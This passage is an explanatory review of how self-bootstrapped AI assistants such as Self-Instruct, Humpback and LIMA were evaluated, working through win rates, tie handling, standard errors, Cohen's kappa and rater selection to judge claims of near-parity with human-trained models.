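# How helpful are self-bootstrapped AI assistants? The measurements and their validity

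## What self-bootstrapped assistants are and what is claimed for them

A self-bootstrapped assistant is a language model that has learned to follow instructions mostly from data it generated, labelled or selected itself, starting from a small set of examples that people wrote. Research groups have built such assistants since late 2022, and several reported that theirs performed nearly as well as, or better than, assistants that took far more human labour to train. The groups measured performance in different ways. Some graded the answers themselves, some paid crowd workers to choose between two answers, and many used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to make that choice.

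An assistant normally starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to OpenAI's base model GPT-3 in *Self-Instruct*, it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, in which they continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to respond to new instructions in the same way.

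Writing those pairs by hand takes a lot of work. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors, who wrote responses for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked model responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which response a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give responses that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the resulting assistants are called InstructGPT.

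Developers can avoid most of that labour by distillation, which means training their model on the outputs of a different and usually stronger one. Stanford's Alpaca is a well-known example. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Alpaca's training instructions came from GPT-3.5, a larger model that had already been instruction-tuned. Alpaca therefore depends on whatever human work went into GPT-3.5, so its quality is poor evidence that a model can teach itself.

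The literature does not always distinguish models tuned on their own output from models tuned on a stronger model's output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classifies Alpaca as "self-instruction tuning", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Self-Instruct as a way to tune smaller models on data from a stronger, proprietary one. In the original experiment, GPT-3 was tuned on data it had generated itself, with no stronger model involved. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement broadly enough to include teacher models and outside reward models, provided the loop runs without people. That definition may suit a survey, but it is too loose for judging claims of parity, because a stronger teacher can account for a good part of the result. When Wang and colleagues kept their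 generated instructions but had a later InstructGPT model rewrite the responses, the tuned GPT-3 did 10% better.

### How Self-Instruct, Humpback and LIMA got their data

Self-Instruct began with a pool of 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with one worked example. At each step, GPT-3 was given eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and continued the list. It then wrote an input and a response for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it chose the label first and then wrote an input to fit, because writing the input first produced inputs that nearly all had the same label. For example, when asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, it wrote grammatical ones. Filters removed malformed examples and instructions whose wording overlapped too much with existing ones. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439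 worked instances, which cost around $600 to generate. Wang and colleagues then spent another $338 tuning GPT-3 on them. One of the researchers checked 200 instances and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable.

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta worked in the opposite direction to build Humpback. They took existing web text as the response and had a model write an instruction that the text would answer. They started with 3,200 highly ranked instruction-response pairs from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used these pairs to train two versions of the base model LLaMA, one to predict an instruction from a response and one to respond to instructions. The first version wrote instructions for 502,000 segments of web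 pages. The second scored each resulting pair for quality on a five-point scale. The team retrained on the best pairs, used the improved model to score all the pairs again, and retrained once more. The final selection held 41,821 pairs.

Humpback's responses are human writing, while the model writes the instructions and selects the pairs. The selection matters a great deal, since training on unselected pairs brought no improvement, however many Li and colleagues added. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that successful self-training seems to depend on careful generation and filtering, because in newer experiments models that repeatedly continued pretraining on their own raw text got no better. Humpback's filter was rather rough. When tested on 250 pairs that one of the researchers had labelled, about half of those the first retrained model picked were of high quality.

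LIMA is the comparison that makes Humpback's result interesting, and it was trained without self-generated data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. They used no reinforcement learning. They hypothesized that a few excellent examples would be as effective as many ordinary ones.

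### The headline claims

Later projects had the model do more of the work. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes Dromedary, an assistant built from LLaMA with fewer than 300 lines of human annotation. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model repeatedly grade its own responses and learn from the better ones. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced SAO, a method in which the model generates the prompts, the responses and the preferences between responses.

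The table gives the main claims as their makers stated them, with LIMA's claim included for comparison. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model picks the better of two responses to each of 805 prompts.

| Who claims it | Assistant and rival | Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Self-Instruct GPT-3 against InstructGPT (version 001) | 39.9 against 40.8 points on 119 unseen tasks | Overlap of wording with reference answers |
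| Wang and colleagues | The same two | 5 points behind in the share of acceptable responses to 252 instructions | Ratings by the researchers |
| Li and colleagues | Humpback 65B against LIMA 65B | Win rate of 83.7% against 62.7%, both measured against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 as judge |
| Li and colleagues | Humpback against LIMA, text-davinci-003, Claude and others | People prefer Humpback's responses | Choices by crowd workers |
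| Zhou and colleagues | LIMA against GPT-4, Bard and text-davinci-003 | As good or better in 43%, 58% and 65% of cases | Choices by crowd workers, 300 prompts |
| Yuan and colleagues | Self-rewarding Llama 2 70B against Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an older GPT-4 | Win rate of 20.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, higher than the rivals' | GPT-4 as judge |
| Yin and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B with SAO against GPT-4o | Win rate of 66.0% against 51.3%, both measured against GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |

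Some of these claims are narrower than they look. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT version in the first two rows by supervised tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that human raters had given the top score, without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues chose it because it came closest to their set-up, and they say that the newer versions were more powerful. Humpback used more human annotation than LIMA, starting from 3,200 human examples where LIMA had 1,000. The comparison relevant to saving labour is with an Open Assistant model of 33 billion parameters. That model used 161,000 annotated examples and RLHF and reached a win rate of 66.5%, against 79.8% for Humpback at the same size.

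The word "self" also needs qualifying in the last two rows, because both methods relied on an existing assistant. The new prompts for the self-rewarding model came mainly from Llama 2-Chat, a finished assistant trained with well over a million human annotations, although Yuan and colleagues add that the model can write its own prompts too. SAO started from a version of Gemma that Google had already tuned to follow instructions, so its result is evidence about improving an existing assistant and provides little evidence about making one from a base model.

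### What near-parity can mean

When a self-bootstrapped assistant and its rival score equally, the result strictly applies only to the raters and prompts used. For example, suppose researchers write 252 instructions and find two models' responses about equally acceptable. That finding can be sound and still not hold for other instructions, or for raters with different tastes.

Most readers, though, want to know whether people would get as much help from one assistant as from the other. How well the tests show this depends on whether their prompts resemble what people ask and on whose preferences count. Of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% called for generating text and 3.5% for classification, whereas the research benchmark behind the first row of the table leans towards classification, as Wang and colleagues note. Ouyang and colleagues also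 concede that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Raters seldom use the responses they compare, and someone who cooks the recipe or runs the code may reach a different verdict.

A still stronger claim is that the two models have equal underlying ability, meaning that they know as much and can solve the same problems. Zhou and colleagues propose, in their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If they are right, tuning could raise a model's ratings a lot while barely changing its ability.

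The SAO result fits this picture fairly well. Gemma's win rate rose from 38.1% to 66.0%, while its average over six benchmarks with known answers went from 74.28 to 74.41. Yin and colleagues reasonably count the stable benchmark average as a success, since tuning often lowers such scores. But the 66.0% win rate is not evidence that a 9-billion-parameter model had overtaken GPT-4o in capability. Yuan and colleagues likewise found no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and suggest that their training mainly helps the model make better use of knowledge it already has.

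Humpback 65B and LIMA 65B share a base model, so a gap between them must come from the tuning or the measurement. Humpback and Claude have different base models, so comparing them mixes the effects of tuning with those of pretraining.

### Win rate, standard error, kappa and bias

A win rate is the share of prompts on which raters prefer the tested model's response to that of a fixed reference model. It can only be interpreted relative to that reference. Humpback's win rate of 83.7% and the self-rewarding model's 20.4% do not show that Humpback is better, because the self-rewarding model was compared with a much stronger reference model.

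A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In one comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the model from the third round of training won 47.7% of the prompts against its predecessor, lost 12.5% and tied on 39.8%. Its win rate is 47.7% if only wins count, 67.6% if ties count as half a win, and 87.5% if ties count as wins. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 counts ties as wins.

Any test uses a limited number of prompts, and another draw of prompts would have given a somewhat different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from an imagined, much larger population. If *p* is the observed win rate and *n* the number of prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

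SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For Humpback, *p* = 0.837 and *n* = 805, so SE = √(0.837 × 0.163 / 805) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 81.2% to 86.3%. LIMA's standard error on the same test is 1.7 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.3² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.1 points. The gap of 21 points is about ten times that, so luck in the choice of prompts cannot explain it. Miller recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt, which usually reduces the standard error because models tend to do badly on the same prompts.

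Smaller differences between models can be due to chance. *evalci* (2026) reports a re-analysis of a public comparison of many models in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. The formula also understates uncertainty when there are few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

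Raters disagree too, and Cohen's kappa measures how far two of them agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. If two raters agree on 85% of responses and each accepts half of all responses, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and κ = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is respectable. If each accepts 90% instead, chance would give 82% agreement, and κ drops to 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which makes the same 85% agreement close to worthless.

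The sampling error in Miller's formula is random. It moves the result up or down by chance and shrinks as the number of prompts grows, halving when the number quadruples. Bias moves the result in the same direction every time. If a judge's preference for long answers adds five points to a wordy model's win rate on 805 prompts, it will also add five points on 80,500. With the larger test, Humpback's interval would narrow to about a quarter of a point on either side but would still be centred on the wrong value. A high kappa doesn't rule out this bias either, because two raters who both favour long answers will agree with each other very well.

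## Ratings by the authors: Self-Instruct against InstructGPT

The claim that Self-Instruct came within 5 points of InstructGPT rests on 252 instructions and one person's grades. Wang and colleagues wanted a test closer to everyday use than the research benchmark, on which their model had also scored nearly as high as InstructGPT. Some of them listed areas where a language model might be useful, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote instructions with target responses for each area. They deliberately varied the format, so some tasks called for tables, code or equations. One instruction asks for tips on keeping calm during a class presentation, and another asks for a plain English translation of a formula in first-order logic.

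Eight models each gave one response to every instruction. Two of the paper's authors, who had helped write the instructions, then graded the responses from A to D. An A meant a valid and satisfying response, a B an acceptable one with minor errors or imperfections, a C a relevant one with significant errors, and a D an irrelevant or invalid one. The two graders agreed on how to apply the scale before working independently. A spreadsheet showed them the instruction, the target response and the models' responses, which were in random order and without the models' names.

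The published counts, shown in the table, come from one of the two raters. Wang and colleagues say the other rater's grades showed the same trends but give no figures for them. For comparison, the researchers tuned GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Acceptable (A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
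| GPT-3, untuned | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 | 41.3% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 | 54.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 | 63.9% |
| InstructGPT 001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 | 68.7% |
| InstructGPT 002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 82.5% |
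| InstructGPT 003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 88.1% |

Self-Instruct gave acceptable responses to 161 of the 252 instructions and InstructGPT to 173, so the gap in the headline claim is 12 responses, or 4.8 percentage points. If only A ratings count, the totals are 112 and 128, and the gap widens to 6.3 points because slightly more of Self-Instruct's acceptable responses were rated B. That change comes from four responses, so it doesn't matter much by itself.

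What counts as a B matters more. One instruction asked for several examples of what people say when someone arrives safely. The Self-Instruct model gave only one, "Thank God, I made it", and got a B. A stricter rater could have called that a significant error. The gap between the models is 12 instructions, so moving the line between B and C slightly could double the gap or remove it, if the change affected one model more than the other.

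Self-Instruct failed on 36% of the instructions and InstructGPT 001 on 31%, so the two models were close, but each failed about one time in three. A preference test would not have shown how often they failed.

### How uncertain the gap is

The rater graded both models on the same prompts, so the sampling error of the gap depends on how often the two verdicts differed. Let *n* be the number of prompts, *g* the gap, and *d* the share of prompts on which the rater accepted one model's response and rejected the other's. The standard error is then

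SE = √( (*d* − *g*²) / *n* )

This comes from scoring each prompt +1 if only InstructGPT's response was acceptable, −1 if only Self-Instruct's was, and 0 if the rater gave both the same verdict. The average of these scores is *g*. Squaring turns every −1 into +1, so the squares average *d*. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which here is *d* − *g*². Dividing the variance by *n* and taking the square root gives the standard error of *g*.

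The published counts determine *g* but leave *d* open. Wang and colleagues released the 252 tasks in the project's code repository, but its README mentions no grades for individual responses, so *d* has to be an assumption. It could be as low as 5%, if InstructGPT succeeded wherever Self-Instruct did, and as high as 67%, if the two never failed on the same prompt. If their failures were unrelated, *d* would be about 45%. Models tend to fail on the same hard prompts, so 30% seems a reasonable guess. With *g* = 0.05 and *n* = 252,

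SE = √( (0.30 − 0.0025) / 252 ) ≈ 0.034

and the 95% interval is 5 points plus or minus 6.7. It runs from InstructGPT being 1.7 points behind to its being 11.7 points ahead. The conclusion does not depend much on the guess. At a *d* of 45% the margin grows to 8.3 points, and the interval excludes zero only if *d* is below about 17%.

The test was too small to tell whether the two models are tied. The interval contains zero, but it also contains a lead of 11 points for InstructGPT, and the data are about as compatible with that lead as with none. If InstructGPT's true lead were exactly 5 points, a test with 252 prompts and the same *d* would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. Finding it four times in five would take about 930 prompts.

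Showing that two models are equal takes a different procedure. Researchers first have to say how large a difference they would ignore, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If they chose 5 points, even two models with identical scores would need about 460 prompts to pass. Wang and colleagues claim only that their model is "quite close in performance", which fairly describes the counts, but they give no margin of error for the gap.

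All of this analysis treats the 252 prompts as a random draw from the kind of prompt these particular people would write, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be on other people's requests. Wang and colleagues expect that their method may be brittle on uncommon and creative instructions, because language models gain most on uses of language that are frequent in their training text.

### Experts grading their own project

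Wang and colleagues had a good reason to do the grading themselves. They argue that ordinary crowd workers could not judge many of the tasks, such as writing a program or translating logic. Their logic example supports this. The formula says, roughly, that there is someone who, if he is a soldier, is the general of everyone. The Self-Instruct model wrote, "There exists a soldier such that for every general, he is a general." The rater gave it a C, but someone who doesn't read logical notation would have little to judge it by except that the sentence sounds a bit odd. Whoever wrote the instruction also knows what it was meant to ask for.

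The two raters agreed reasonably well. On the four-level scale, Cohen's kappa was 0.58 in the paper's appendix and 0.57 in its main text. Kappa counts a disagreement between A and B the same as one between A and D, so Wang and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation, which accounts for the grades' order, and got 0.81. When they reduced the grades to acceptable or not, kappa rose to 0.75. This figure is the most relevant because the 5-point gap uses the same division.

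A kappa of 0.75 still leaves a fair amount of disagreement. The published rater accepted 54% of the responses across all eight models. If the other rater accepted about as many, the two agreed on roughly 88% of responses and disagreed on one in eight. That is about 31 of the 252 responses from a typical model, whereas the gap between Self-Instruct and InstructGPT 001 is 12. Many such disagreements cancel out in the totals, because each rater is sometimes the more generous one. But 0.75 probably overstates the raters' agreement on these two models. Untuned GPT-3 failed on all but one of the instructions, which left very little to disagree about, and the raters presumably differed more often over the models in the middle of the table. The second rater's counts would show whether the gap was nearer 2 points or 9, but the paper does not report them.

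The raters also had a stake in the result. Hiding the models' names only partly solves this problem, because people who have read a lot of their own model's output may recognize its style. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale. The same rater scored InstructGPT 002 and 003 far above Self-Instruct, which someone determined to favour their own model would hardly have done. It is harder to rule out a bias of a few points, which is the size of the difference claimed.

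Agreeing on standards beforehand also makes the grades more consistent, and so raises kappa, without making them more like the grades an outsider would give. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) also used an absolute scale, but it rated several dimensions of quality separately and compared different human and model evaluators, so readers can see how much a result depends on who rated the responses.

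The choice of prompts may have helped Self-Instruct more than the grading did, because the seed tasks and the test came from the same research group. Wang and colleagues checked for overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording two texts share in the same order. The average similarity between a seed instruction and the closest test instruction was 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the research benchmark. Only one instruction, "answer the following question", appeared in both sets, and the questions that followed it were different. The model had therefore not seen the test in advance, but ROUGE-L would not detect a shared idea of what an interesting request looks like.

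Another of their results suggests that this kind of fit matters. GPT-3 received an A on 31.0% of the test instructions when they tuned it on the 175 seed tasks alone, compared with 29.4% when they tuned it on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions.

This is certainly partly because the public collections suit everyday requests badly. Ouyang and colleagues found the same problem with different raters and with prompts from OpenAI's customers, where GPT-3 tuned on T0 data did slightly worse than GPT-3 tuned on human demonstrations. Self-Instruct's large lead over the public data is therefore believable. The comparison with InstructGPT is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had trained its model for its customers' requests and Wang and colleagues tested it on requests of their own. Nobody has measured how much this mismatch affected the scores, but even a few points would matter.

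### Which InstructGPT

The name InstructGPT covers several models, and the one in this comparison was text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning. Readers who know InstructGPT as the model that introduced RLHF to a wide public could easily misread the result as showing that self-generated data had nearly matched RLHF.

Many people in the field wrongly believed at the time that OpenAI had used RLHF on text-davinci-002. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, describes how its author spent months discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom objected that OpenAI had not used RLHF on it. OpenAI later published an index of its models, which shows that it made 002 by the same supervised method as 001, and 003 by reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language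 Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for 002 and 003.

Wang and colleagues describe 001 as the product of "supervised fine-tuning with human demonstrations", but OpenAI also used top-rated model responses. According to the LessWrong discussion, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, said that these responses came from a mix of previously trained models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models, so some of them may have gone through RLHF. In that case, 001 would have learned a little from RLHF indirectly.

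Wang and colleagues had a sound reason for picking InstructGPT 001, since it was the engine closest to their own set-up. OpenAI trained the later engines on more data, including code and recent user queries, or with other algorithms. The paper states this choice and also reports the results for 002 and 003.

Those results count against the claim about RLHF. InstructGPT 003, the only one of the three that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, gave acceptable responses to 88.1% of the instructions, 24 points more than Self-Instruct. Its lead was 32 points when only A ratings were counted. Sampling error cannot explain a difference that large, because the margin is only 8 points even with the largest *d* consistent with the counts.

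Reinforcement learning does not explain most of the 24-point gap either. InstructGPT 002 had none and was already 19 points ahead of Self-Instruct, and 003 added fewer than 6 points to that. Most of the gap must have come from whatever else OpenAI changed between 001 and 002. Ouyang and colleagues provide a cleaner estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning. They compared their RLHF model with one tuned only on demonstrations, and contractors preferred the RLHF model's response 73.4% of the time. If Self-Instruct does roughly equal early supervised tuning on human data, it is therefore probably still well short of RLHF.

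### Errors in the training data

Self-Instruct reached its score with training data that contained many mistakes. A researcher checked 200 examples and found that only 58% of the responses were acceptable, 79% of the inputs were appropriate, and only 54% of the examples had no problems in any part. The repository's README therefore includes a warning that 46% of the data points may have problems. In one bad example, GPT-3 responded to the instruction "What is your salary?" with a few lines of program code. The 58% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, and because only one person checked the examples, there is no measure of agreement between raters.

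The check also makes the result for untuned GPT-3 less dramatic. The model gave only one acceptable response to the 252 test instructions, but more than half of the training responses it wrote were correct. It did better on those because it was shown worked examples from other tasks, which it was not given in the test. The tasks it generated may also have been easier than the researchers' tasks. Even so, much of the rise from 0.4% to 64% probably reflects GPT-3 learning to respond without examples and to stop when it had finished, more than any new skill. Wang and colleagues also lean towards this view, conjecturing that large models have already learned a good deal about instructions from pretraining and that another process might replace human feedback in drawing it out.

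The errors did limit the model's performance, though. Tuning on responses rewritten by InstructGPT 003 raised the model's share of A ratings on the 252 test instructions from 44.4% to 54.4%. If the verdicts on the two versions differed for 30% of the instructions, the gain has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. Adding more data of the original quality had helped much less, with hardly any improvement beyond about 16,000 instructions.

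GPT-3 trained on the rewritten responses earned slightly more As than InstructGPT 001 (54.4% against 50.8%), a difference well within the sampling error. This version of GPT-3 was a distilled model, and it remained 22 points behind its teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest two other ways to improve the data: employing human annotators or training a reward model to select better responses. Both would bring back some of the human labour that Self-Instruct was designed to avoid.

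## Preferences of crowd workers and users

The most obvious problem with the Self-Instruct ratings is that the researchers graded their own model. Hiring crowd workers solves this, because they have no stake in the result. Their task is also simpler than grading from A to D, since they read a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. LIMA and Humpback were both evaluated this way. But a choice between two responses doesn't show whether either is correct, and workers paid by the task may not check.

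### LIMA against five rivals

Zhou and colleagues used 300 prompts. They wrote 230 and took the other 70 from AskReddit, a Reddit forum for questions. They compared LIMA with GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard, text-davinci-003 (the model called InstructGPT 003 above) and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that they had tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. For each prompt, workers saw LIMA's response and another model's, unlabeled and in random order. They could choose either one as significantly better or say that neither was. The researchers asked them to imagine that they needed the answer themselves.

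| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred | LIMA's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | −39 ± 9 |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | −30 ± 9 |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | −9 ± 10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | +9 ± 10 |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | +27 ± 10 |

LIMA's lead is the share of prompts on which workers preferred LIMA minus the share on which they preferred the rival. The 95% margins use the same formula as those for the gap between Self-Instruct and InstructGPT, except that *d* is now the share of prompts without a tie.

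LIMA's headline figure of 43% against GPT-4 combines 18% wins and 25% ties. Workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases, so by the same count GPT-4 was equivalent or preferred in 82%. When ties count as successes, two equally good models would each score above 50%. If two identical models tied on 25% of prompts, for example, each would win half of the rest and so be equivalent or preferred in 62.5% of cases. LIMA's 58% against Bard is below that level, and workers preferred Bard more often than LIMA even though the figure is above 50%.

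The result against text-davinci-003 matters most for the argument that careful tuning can replace reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues call LIMA's win over a model trained with RLHF striking. But LIMA's lead of 9 points has a margin of 10, so it could be due to the choice of prompts. Its lead over Alpaca 65B is much firmer. Both models also started from the same LLaMA model, so these workers preferred the responses produced by tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to those produced by tuning on 52,000 distilled ones.

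LIMA also had some advantage because its test prompts resembled its training prompts. One group of co-authors wrote the training prompts and another wrote the test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge "significant contact between the groups", which gave them shared ideas about what to ask. When they examined 50 of LIMA's responses themselves, they found that 43 of the prompts had a training example in a related format.

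LIMA's makers also graded those 50 responses, and judged 50% excellent, 38% adequate and 12% failures. Workers preferred GPT-4 on 57% of prompts, far more than the 12% failure rate, which suggests that LIMA mostly lost with responses its makers considered acceptable. Users might not mind such losses very much.

### Half a point for a tie

To measure agreement between raters, Zhou and colleagues had several people judge the same 50 pairs of responses. On each pair, two raters scored one point if they gave the same verdict, half a point if exactly one of them called a tie, and nothing if they chose opposite winners. Agreement averaged 82% between two crowd workers, 81% between a crowd worker and an author, and 78% between two authors.

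These numbers look high partly because the score is generous to guesswork. Suppose two raters choose at random, picking the first response with probability *a*, the second with probability *b* and a tie with probability *t*. They give the same verdict with probability *a*² + *b*² + *t*². Exactly one of them calls a tie with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*), which earns half credit and so contributes *t* − *t*². The expected score is the sum,

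*a*² + *b*² + *t*

If each option has probability one third, this comes to 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/3 = 5/9, or about 56%. At the average tie rate in LIMA's study, 23%, it is about 53%. A rater who called every pair a tie without reading anything would score about 61% against another rater with a 23% tie rate.

If we take chance agreement to be 56% and correct for it as Cohen's kappa does, a score of 82% becomes 0.60 and a score of 78% becomes 0.51. This is respectable agreement, similar to what the two Self-Instruct raters reached on their four-level scale. A score of 82% also means that two crowd workers chose opposite winners on at most 18% of the pairs.

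With only 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to 11 points, so the scores are not good evidence that crowd workers agreed with each other more than the authors did. The researchers had also given candidates a trial task and kept those with the highest agreement, so an unselected group of workers would probably have agreed less.

### Choosing Humpback's raters

Li and colleagues used the same three options to compare Humpback with its rivals. They drew on 1,130 prompts from seven sources, including the 300 from LIMA's study. In the first version of the paper, they set aside 250 prompts for judging the quality of responses, but they dropped this number from the later version, so the size of the human study is unclear. With 250 prompts and LIMA's tie rate, a lead would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

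The workers preferred Humpback to LIMA, text-davinci-003, Claude, Guanaco (LLaMA tuned on 9,000 Open Assistant examples) and Falcon-Instruct (a 40-billion-parameter model tuned on distilled data). Li and colleagues describe these preferences as roughly consistent with GPT-4's. This is less clear for Claude, which had a higher win rate against text-davinci-003 than Humpback did in the automatic test (88.4% vs. 83.7%). The automatic test therefore doesn't support the workers' preference for Humpback over Claude, though the two results can both be right, since the prompts differed and a direct comparison need not match an indirect one.

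The researchers accepted 29 of 1,000 applicants as raters. Applicants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of 99% and an address in one of six English-speaking countries. They then took a screening test. To build it, the researchers used a small version of LIMA to write two responses to each of 200 prompts, and four of them marked which response they preferred. They kept 10 pairs that required careful reading and on which all four had chosen the same winner. Applicants had to match the researchers' choices more than 85% of the time, with ties counting half, and explain each choice in writing. The researchers rejected applicants whose explanations made no sense.

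This screening is reasonable, because someone who clicks at random adds noise to the study, and when four researchers all agree on a pair, they have probably noticed a real difference. The written reasons were necessary because 10 pairs are too few to exclude lucky guessers. About 11 in every 1,000 applicants who flipped a coin for each pair would get at least 9 right, which would be enough to pass if no reasons were required.

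The same test also selects for the researchers' taste. An attentive applicant who likes short answers or distrusts a confident tone could fail it by disagreeing with the researchers twice. Their taste had also shaped Humpback, because the model scored candidate training pairs using a rubric they had written. A response that was complete and helpful but read like a blog post got only 3 points out of 5. The highest scores went to well-organized responses that sounded as if an AI assistant had written them, and the final training set included only pairs that scored at least 4.5. If the researchers looked for the same qualities in the screening pairs, they chose raters who shared the standard that Humpback had learned from.

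It is hard to say how far the screening favoured Humpback. A version of LIMA wrote both responses in every screening pair, so applicants could not pass by recognizing Humpback's style. Five of the eight Humpback authors had also worked on LIMA, so the team had little reason to want it to look bad. Screening probably improved the comparison with LIMA more than it distorted it. Still, the study measured the preferences of 29 people whose judgement resembles the researchers', which does not establish that people in general prefer Humpback. Li and colleagues could have tested whether the preference holds more widely by having outsiders label the screening pairs, or by letting some rejected applicants rate the responses too.

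Even careful raters can miss factual errors. The question in the illustration of the screening test is about the best species of moss for a rock garden in the Midwest. Neither response names a species, and one falsely states that moss is not a plant. A worker choosing the answer that "satisfies your need" has no particular reason to check that claim.

### High ratings without new knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known warning about crowd preferences in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained imitation models, which are distilled models meant to reproduce the behaviour of a commercial assistant, in this case ChatGPT. They tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) from their main training set, which consisted of ChatGPT conversations and answers posted online or collected by other researchers.

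In the human test, 71 workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Like LIMA's 43%, this figure counts ties as successes, so a model compared with itself would score 70% if 40% of the comparisons were ties. The result is therefore evidence of rough parity, not that workers usually preferred the imitation model.

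Results were very different on tests with known answers. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), Natural Questions (questions about facts found in Wikipedia) and HumanEval (programming problems). Training on the ChatGPT conversations improved none of these scores and lowered some. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. A version trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions reached 27, so imitation could improve a narrow skill when the data covered it.

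The models did learn ChatGPT's style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%. A second response from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of untuned LLaMA's responses and 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain a machine learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

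Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or plenty of time are misled by confident, well-structured answers. Their evidence is a little indirect. They removed coding prompts from the human test because crowd workers could not review them reliably, and then counted coding among the abilities the models lacked. They also report no expert check of the responses to the 255 prompts, so some of the 70% may be good answers to easy questions. The workers could detect some differences in ability, because their ratings rose when the researchers used a larger base model, though they levelled off when the researchers only added more imitation data.

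### What carries over to models that teach themselves

The study groups Self-Instruct with the imitation projects, although Wang and colleagues' main model was GPT-3 trained on its own output. The study's results therefore need to be separated by training method before they are applied to self-bootstrapped assistants.

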